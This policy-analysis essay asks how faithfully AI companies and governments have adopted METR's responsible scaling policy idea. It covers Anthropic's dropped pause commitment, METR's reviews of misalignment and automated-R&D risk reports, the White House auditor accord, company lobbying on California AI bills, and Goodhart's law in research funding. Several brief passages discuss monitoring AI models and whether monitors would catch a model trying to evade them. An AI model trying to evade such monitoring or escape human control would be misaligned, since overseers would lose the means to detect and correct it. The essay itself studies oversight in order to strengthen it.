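Damien King, who runs the Caribbean Policy Research Institute in Jamaica, told a conference of think tanks in 2025 about a minister who had enthusiastically endorsed one of the institute's reports. According to On Think Tanks, the minister carried out none of its recommendations in the next seven years. Anyone counting endorsements would still have recorded the report as a success. King now advises think tanks to study how ministries work internally, because civil servants outlast ministers and often decide whether a policy goes ahead.

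That case is easy to judge because the minister changed nothing, but cases where people adopt part of an idea and keep its name are harder.

### Checking the working parts

Fidelity of adoption is how much an adopter keeps of what an idea needs to work. To test it, an evaluator should list the necessary parts from the original proposal before looking at the adopted version, then check which of them the adopter kept, weakened or dropped. An evaluator who sees the adopted version first may be tempted to decide that whatever is missing was optional.

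The evaluator has to ask what each missing part did and whether anything else now does it. Counting the surviving parts is not enough, because losing one part can make the rest useless, as when a smoke alarm has a sensor and a battery but no siren. Adopters sometimes have good reason to change a part, since they may be the first to find out that it doesn't work.

### What METR proposed

Frontier safety frameworks suit this test because the people who proposed them listed the components. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy tying dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, set out the idea in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. It called the framework a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.

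METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five components of such a policy. A company should state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue (limits), what safeguards would contain the danger (protections), and how it will test for early warning signs (evaluation). It should be prepared to pause development if a model passes a limit before the safeguards are ready (response), and it should let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments (accountability).

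Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have to stop users from getting that help and keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It would not deploy the model, even internally, unless it could prevent misuse, and it would not develop more models with that ability until it could secure the weights.

Without a required response to dangerous test results, a company can set limits, run tests, discover a danger, and still carry on. METR hoped that the policies would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because a company would stop only if its tests found something dangerous. A policy that never requires the company to stop offers little to the first group.

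METR allowed one exception. A company could continue if it believed its competitors' work was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. It also worried about "lack of fidelity in communication about what an RSP needs to do".

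### Twelve policies compared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. METR had already been advising several organisations, so the dates do not show who influenced whom. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later.

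By December 2025, twelve companies had done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks all twelve for nine elements. The table matches six of these elements to the 2023 components and shows five of the companies.

| 2023 component | Element in the 2025 comparison | Anthropic (v2.2) | Amazon | xAI | Nvidia | Cohere | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9 |
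| Protections | Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Evaluation | Timing of tests | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 8 |
| Accountability | Oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |

On average, the policies contained 82% of the nine elements, but only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contained all nine. These six were also the only ones with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Every company promised some form of oversight, which is much less demanding than a promise to halt either one.

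The comparison records whether an element is present, which can hide large differences in strength. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The comparison also counts xAI as having thresholds, but xAI wrote that it "may utilize" them. Cohere's policy deals with problems such as malware and discriminatory results, most of which are far from the catastrophes METR had in mind. METR was also checking versions of its own idea, which gave it some reason to count generously.

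A company may also fail to follow a policy whose text is complete. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses in its policy's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three.

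A policy's details can also change without affecting its score. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This may have been reasonable, since few companies could stop a skilled spy on their own staff. But METR's comparison would have credited Anthropic with security for its model weights both before and after the change.

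### The idea in law

The laws on safety frameworks in California and New York grew partly out of these company policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and comply with a framework that covers how they set and assess capability thresholds. This strengthens accountability, because a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. But the company still writes much of the framework, so it can comply with one that never requires it to stop.

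The code of practice for the EU AI Act is closer to METR's proposal. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and may proceed only if they themselves determine that the risks are acceptable.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that the company had to have in place before its models became more capable. Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

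Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for GovAI, that the new version removes that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model is now a recommendation.

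The pause commitment always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

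Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. The Roadmap lists public goals for safety work, which Anthropic does not treat as binding.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a mixed account of the old policy. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, but its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies were finished. Governments had also moved slowly,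 and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the work on the new version and defended it in detail. METR thanked him in 2023 for helping with the framing and language of its proposal, so he is well placed to know what the people behind that proposal intended, though he is also defending his own work.

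Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He and METR had wanted to press companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. In his experience, the policy worked well when it set a difficult but achievable target, such as making the biological filters hard to evade. Unachievable targets did harm because they gave the company a reason to argue that a model had not crossed the threshold that would trigger them.

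He also thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. A pause might still be right in some future situation, but he doubts anyone can define that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some recalled employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and said that people had relied on it when choosing where to work. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the link between a dangerous capability and a pause. They argued that a company has not committed itself to much if it can rewrite a commitment when it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to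 whom.

The escape clause was in the text, so careful readers could see that the commitment was conditional. But Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company benefited from a reputation for being willing to stop, and it had some responsibility for what people believed.

Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They still think it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, because breaking the old commitment would have brought public scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They add that if Anthropic thinks one company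 cannot solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation.

### Lost fidelity or learning

Whether Anthropic lost part of the idea or improved it depends on what the pause commitment was for. It pressured the company to finish its safeguards. It would also have warned the world that a model was dangerous, and it was supposed to keep the company from developing or releasing that model.

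Some of the pressure now comes from the Roadmap. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is a useful result, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the outcome, and finishing early may mean the goal was too easy.

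Whether the Risk Reports can supply the warning depends on their evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the first report based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the second report, published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

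Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything from it. In November METR published two more reviews, with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

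The public probably learns more about the dangers of Anthropic's models from these documents than it would have from the old policy. It can read an outside organisation's doubts about the company's reasoning, which is much better than having only the company's word. But the policy would not require Anthropic to stop if a report found the risk unacceptable.

The revision therefore partly reflected what Anthropic had learned and partly departed from METR's original idea. Anthropic learned that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a line, and that achievable goals motivated its staff better than impossible ones. But METR had already discussed the problem that cautious companies might fall behind reckless ones in 2023, and its answer was to let a company continue if it publicly admitted the danger. Anthropic must still explain in a Risk Report why it is proceeding, but it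 no longer has a commitment to stop, so it doesn't need an exception to continue.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, as any company is. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still in force in early December, according to Anthropic.

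Then, on 30 November, Anthropic did much of what it had stopped promising to do. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Karnofsky's supporters can fairly say that Anthropic did not need a binding promise to slow down. Critics can reply that the company decided when to slow down and can decide when to speed up again, without having to meet any standard it set beforehand.

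### The White House accord

Evaluators can still apply the test in advance to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor to check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

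These layers correspond to METR's evaluation and accountability components but do not include capability limits or conditions for stopping. That omission limits what the accord could achieve even if every company followed it. The accord is unfaithful to METR's proposal only if somebody presents it as a version of that proposal.

The accord borrows the idea of an outside audit. For an audit to work, auditors need a standard to check against, access to the evidence, and enough independence to report bad news. Somebody outside the company also has to learn the result, and the company has to act on it.

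In early December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum internal standards to these safeguards, and try to convene the independent board committee |

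The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the December deadline tests only whether the companies have adopted the label. On 1 January, a journalist could truthfully report that all six companies had outside auditors even if those auditors had not audited anything. The minimum standards are not due until a month later. Hiring an auditor early is fine, especially if the auditor helps to shape the standards.

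It may also be too early to audit the most important claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people have begun to talk about auditing before there is much to audit. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring system was running, but would find it much harder to tell whether the system would catch a model trying to avoid it.

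METR's experience with Anthropic suggests what to ask about the new auditors. In October METR had only Anthropic's own report, and in November it saw far more but could not publish most of its best evidence. To judge the accord fairly, an evaluator should decide now what would count as a real audit. They could ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw, what standard the auditor used, whether the company could veto the report, and what the company changed as a result.

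### Credit and blame for a diluted idea

A label count is the number of organisations that have adopted something with the right name. It would be misleading in a different way in each of these cases.

| Case | What a label count would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| King's report | One ministerial endorsement | The minister carried out none of it |
| Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Twelve adoptions | Six lacked at least one of the conditions for halting |
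| Anthropic's version 3.0 | No change | The company dropped a commitment and added new reports |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Nothing | The company did something close to METR's proposal without a commitment to do it |
| White House accord, 1 January 2027 | Up to six companies with auditors | The auditors may not have started |

Researchers can get too much credit as a result. If METR told a funder that twelve companies had adopted its idea, the total would include Cohere, whose policy has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting. Researchers can also get credit for other people's improvements. Anthropic developed its Risk Reports partly from its experience writing up its safeguards in 2025, so if the reports turn out to be the most valuable part of the policy, Anthropic's staff deserve much of the credit.

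Proposals can also get too much blame. Suppose a company's safety framework has no conditions for halting, and the company releases a model it has found to be dangerous, and people die. Journalists might conclude that safety frameworks do not work. But METR's proposal would have required the company to stop, so the disaster would be evidence against the diluted version and, if anything, in favour of the part the company left out.

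Supporters of almost any failed idea can use this defence and claim that nobody tried the real thing. It is more convincing if the researchers named the missing part as essential before anything went wrong, as METR did in 2023. Even then, the researchers may bear some responsibility if adopters keep dropping the same part. METR designed its policies for companies to adopt voluntarily. Half of the first twelve policies lacked a full set of halting conditions, and the first company to adopt one later gave up its commitment to pause. METR can fairly answer that it never expected voluntary policies to be enough. But anyone who now proposes that AI companies promise to stop has to explain why the companies would keep that promise once it became expensive.

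## Adoption by those an idea constrains and those it benefits

A company's promise to stop is worth taking seriously partly because keeping it would be against the company's interest. A company that accepts such a rule must have another reason for doing so, possibly that it found the argument convincing. If so, its support is better evidence for the idea than support from a company that expects to profit.

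Suppose again that 30% of ideas are good. The table gives illustrative adoption rates for a party the ideas benefit and a party they constrain, along with the results of the earlier formula.

| Party | Good ideas adopted | Poor ideas adopted | Chance that an adopted idea is good | Chance that a refused idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 50% | 45% | 32% | 28% |
| Constrained | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |

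The party that benefits adopts nearly half of all ideas, so its support barely changes the reader's opinion of an idea's quality. The constrained party adopts very few, but it is five times as likely to adopt a good idea as a poor one.

When a party refuses an idea that would constrain it, the refusal is hardly any evidence that the idea is poor, just as neglect of a paper is hardly any evidence when few papers are adopted. A refusal by a party that would benefit can be much more informative. Suppose 30% of ideas are good, and the party that would benefit normally adopts 95% of good ideas and 85% of poor ones. An idea it refuses would then have only a 12.5% chance of being good.

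### Statements against interest and costly signals

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, or second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. If a man tells a neighbour that he owes his business partner $5,000 and then dies, the partner may be able to use the remark in court.

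The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because people often mix damaging truths with convenient falsehoods. An evaluator reading a company's letter about a bill can likewise give more weight to passages that accept a burden than to those that ask for a favour.

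The comparison with policy has a limit, though. The dead man knew whether he owed the money, so the court mainly had to worry about his honesty. A company that endorses an AI law is predicting how the law will affect a whole society, and it can be wrong even if it is honest.

In related work in economics, Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a degree could signal a worker's ability to employers even if the course taught nothing, as long as less able people found it harder to complete. Support for a law can signal something about a company in the same way. Suppose a law requiring safety tests would cost a careful AI company $20 million a year, because it already runs most of them, and a careless one $200 million. If a reputation for supporting the law is worth $100 million a year to either company, only the careful one gains by supporting it. Customers can then infer that a company supporting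 the law is careful, but not that the tests make anyone safer, which is what a reader of the original research wants to know. The careful company also gains $80 million a year, so its support isn't against its interest.

### When a constraint is a benefit

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such mixed motives in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day. Politicians could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. With AI laws, a single company can have both the moral and the commercial motive.

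A company may support a costly rule because the rule hurts its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with $20 million.

Even a modest chance of a hidden benefit considerably weakens the evidence. Suppose a company looks constrained by an idea, but there is a one in four chance that it expects to gain from it. With the adoption rates in the table, the chance that an idea the company adopts is good falls from 68% to about 40%. The fall is steep because parties that benefit adopt about ten times as many ideas as constrained ones, so if this company adopts an idea, it probably expects to gain.

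A company may also support a weak law to avoid a strict one. Suppose the weak law would cost it $20 million a year and the strict one $200 million, and that the strict law has a one in four chance of passing unless the weak one passes first. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 million a year, so the company saves an expected $30 million a year by supporting the weak law. An outsider who compares the weak law with no law at all would wrongly conclude that the company is acting against its own interests.

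Supporting an idea can require little sacrifice, either because the supporter can later withdraw, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, or because the support is unlikely to lead to anything. If a chief executive endorses a bill with a 1% chance of passing, the expected burden is only 1% of what the bill would impose.

An idea can be good even if its supporters benefit from it. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness no matter who campaigns for it. The US Army and Navy had an interest in a low estimate of the number of Soviet missiles, but their estimate was still the most accurate.

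### Company positions on SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest models to write safety plans and tied their liability for disasters to the quality of those plans. Most of the big developers resisted it. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill but said it supported federal regulation. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta also sent letters expressing concern. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would weaken America's lead and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry.

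These refusals are weak evidence of whether SB 1047 was a good bill, since the companies had reason to resist a good one too. An objection can still be useful if others can check it, but Senator Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

The refusals are evidence against one version of the capture theory, that SB 1047 would mainly have protected large AI companies from small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed such a bill. Their resistance suggests that SB 1047 would have constrained large companies, which makes Anthropic's more favourable position harder to explain by self-interest.

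Anthropic took that position cautiously, telling the governor in a letter that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). If the letter is read as the Supreme Court read the confession, some passages count for more than others. Anthropic accepted that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable harm, which could have cost it a great deal. It also welcomed mandatory safety plans, but these resembled the plan it already had, and each company could choose the details. Legislators had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, removing a proposed state division whose guidance it considered too rigid. Anthropic described the remaining burden as feasible for "companies like ours".

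KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, a year after the governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Anthropic (2025) said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and would create "a level playing field". It also warned that, without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

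A sceptic could say that Anthropic gave up almost nothing and made other companies match it. A defender could say that it gave up the freedom to disclose less later, when disclosure might be a greater burden. Both could be true. The final bill was also easier to support than an earlier version because legislators had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. A $1 million penalty is very small for a company with billions in revenue. Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, and its letters to legislators could confirm this.

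Anthropic's conduct after SB 53 passed also supports both readings. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, later complained that the compliance framework was weaker than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and did not bind the company at all on internal use of its models. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

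### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors, and controls on the overall pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. These rules would constrain Anthropic far more than SB 53 does.

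Leaders of other AI companies called for limits at about the same time. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence until companies had proved their safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was no way forward without regulation. Yet Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Both accounts can be true because an executive can support regulation in general without supporting Amodei's list.

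Their support has also required little sacrifice so far. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei first calling for one in September. Eleven weeks later there were no new laws, according to VandeHei and Allen.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb its fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small businesses that make custom models cannot. The strength of this raising-rivals'-costs argument depends on whom the law would cover. It is weak against SB 53, which exempts small developers, but would be stronger against a law that also covered small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models, especially ones that people can download and customise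 until few safeguards remain.

Some critics who want more regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could preserve its lead. But the leader also has the most to lose from a mandatory wait, because it could otherwise use the best model to get further ahead. The details of the law would determine which effect was larger.

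*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The question is fair, but wanting a law doesn't show whether a company is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side prefers mutual restraint to a race but loses by holding back alone, so a sincere company would want a law too. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by six weeks is better evidence of sincerity than its essays, because it accepted the disadvantage of holding back without a law.

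### The leaked bill

The best evidence against Anthropic's sincerity is a draft federal bill that it circulated privately to lawmakers until *Politico* published it in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. To block a model, the government would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users, but would not have been required to consider the harm of leaving it available. The bill would also have let outside evaluators certify themselves.

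The draft would also have overridden state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules. In June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). The draft was consistent with that position only if its rules were rigorous, and Hashim considered them weaker overall than those of the FRONTIER Act, though better on security and automated AI research. He feared that the draft would block stricter state laws that were on the way.

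Hashim also suggests that Anthropic, which the Trump administration had already targeted, may have wanted courts to protect it from arbitrary orders. That motive would explain the limits on the government's power better than a wish to burden start-ups would, but it would still mean that Anthropic put its own protection first.

After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and should not weaken companies' liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and welcomes both statements in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They answer much of the criticism, but it is easier to state such terms in an essay than to put them in a bill, so the test is whether Anthropic's next draft contains them.

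| What to check | If Anthropic is persuaded of the need for strict rules | If it mainly wants an advantage or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block models | Its private drafts make the power usable | Its essays support the power and its drafts obstruct it |
| State laws | It accepts stricter ones | It asks Congress to override them |
| Small developers | It supports exempting those that pose little risk | It prefers rules that burden them |
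| A stricter bill gains support | It backs the bill or asks for specific repairs | It offers a weaker substitute |

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Calvin and Amodei tried to settle the matter by listing Anthropic's past decisions. Calvin listed its enormous computing deals, the weakened pause commitment and the leaked bill. Amodei listed costly decisions, such as strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Each man chose his own examples, so neither list is a fair sample. An evaluator would learn more by identifying every recent decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, then checking which one Anthropic favored.

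### Persuasion is not proof

Even if Anthropic is sincere, its support does not show that its proposals would work. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and the company attracts people who share his concern. Its agreement with AI safety researchers therefore partly reflects who founded and joined it, and is weaker evidence than a sceptic changing their mind would be.

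OpenAI comes closer to having changed its position, since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and its leaders asked for shared limits two years later. But it said in 2024 that it supported federal regulation, and its own models may have influenced its leaders more than any research did. Support for limits in general is also poor evidence for any particular limit, such as a 60-day wait.

Outsiders often have to interpret much vaguer statements than these. If an executive order mentions "human flourishing", the phrase may reflect concern about superintelligence or only hopes for growth and better medicine. People with inside contacts can help interpret such language, but a researcher's report that a ministry privately agrees with her deserves some scepticism. Officials are often polite to visitors, she probably meets the most sympathetic ones, and a reputation for influence helps both her career and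 her cause. A report that the ministry has rejected her idea is easier to believe, because it goes against her own interest.

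## What happens when funders reward measured influence

A reputation for influence is worth much more to researchers if their funders pay for it, and this can change how they work. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once rewards depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Gaming is its best-known cause, but a measure can also mislead a funder when everybody is honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which relying on a proxy can defeat its purpose.

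### Four ways to be misled by a score

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score on a measure also selects for noise. A group's influence depends partly on the quality of its work and partly on luck, such as whether a scandal breaks the week it publishes a report. The groups with the highest scores will therefore tend to be luckier than average as well as better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team would be very tall, but its ability would be much less exceptional than its height.

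Suppose a funder supports the top 5% of AI policy groups by measured influence, and that influence and quality both follow a bell curve. These groups will average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in influence (the standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Multiplying 2.06 by the correlation between influence and quality gives their average quality, also in standard deviations above the mean. The correlations in the table are invented.

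| Correlation between influence and quality | Average quality of the top 5%, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of them below average in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a perfect measure) | 2.06 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 42% |

If measured influence has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the funder does better than it would by choosing at random, but about a quarter of its money goes to groups whose work is worse than average. A funder who understands this can assume that a high-scoring group's work is less exceptional than its score suggests. Adjusting for this changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others, as when a new group has one famous report and an older one has ten years of steady work.

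Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. Among groups that give between five and thirty briefings a year, those that give more may well do better research, because officials invite the good groups back. A group that gives 400 has little time for research. A funder that learned the pattern from ordinary groups and then rewards the group with the most briefings will choose one that the pattern doesn't fit.

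Very high scores can mislead even if the relationship between the measure and the goal never changes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. But if huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge differences in the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. This might apply to policy citations because they are very unevenly distributed, although research quality could be just as uneven.

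Causal Goodhart happens when someone treats a sign of quality as a cause of it. For example, a funder might notice that the best groups often testify to legislatures, and pay for media training and an office near the Capitol so that other groups testify too. Testimony used to indicate that officials trusted a group's work, but the grants produce more testimony without improving the work.

Adversarial Goodhart includes gaming the measure. A group could split one report into five briefings, cite itself in comments to regulators, or ask a friendly official for a letter of thanks. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the reward.

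An outsider can also exploit the measure, even if every research group behaves honestly. Suppose an AI company wants light regulation and knows that a foundation funds whichever groups have the most influence. The company can introduce like-minded researchers to legislators and quote their papers in its own lobbying. This raises the researchers' influence scores, so the foundation pays for the research the company prefers.

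If gaming cut the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1, the average quality of the selected groups would fall from about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean to about 0.2. If good and poor groups gamed equally, the variance of gaming would have to be eight times that of the honest scores to cause this drop. A variance equal to that of the honest scores would be enough if poor groups gamed only slightly more than good ones, with a correlation of −0.16 between gaming and quality.

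### Impact case studies in British universities

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the assessment of British universities described earlier. *Selling Impact* (2016) explains that the previous system did not require explicit evidence of impact outside academia. Since 2014, universities have had to provide it in case studies, which counted for 20% of the result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. Impact will again count for 25% in REF 2029, which will help allocate about £2 billion a year.

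About £500 million a year therefore depends on impact. Universities submitted some 7,000 case studies in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023). Each was therefore worth roughly £70,000 a year on average until the next assessment. The best were worth much more, because the funding formula favours top-rated work.

The same article gives the total cost of three successive assessments. The costs of the impact part come from Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* (2015) and *Universities spent average £3 million each 2021 REF*.

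| Assessment | Total cost | Cost of the impact part | Weight of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £66 million | – | – |
| 2014 | £246 million | £55 million | 20% |
| 2021 | £471 million | £141 million | 25% |

In 2021 universities spent about £20,000 on each case study. The total cost of the assessment has risen since 2014. Inflation explains some of the increase, and universities also entered 46% more staff. The official review defended the total cost as 3–4% of the funding that depended on the assessment, compared with an estimated 12% for project grants. The funding bodies have since reduced the number of case studies they require. This and other changes should save nearly £100 million, according to UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*.

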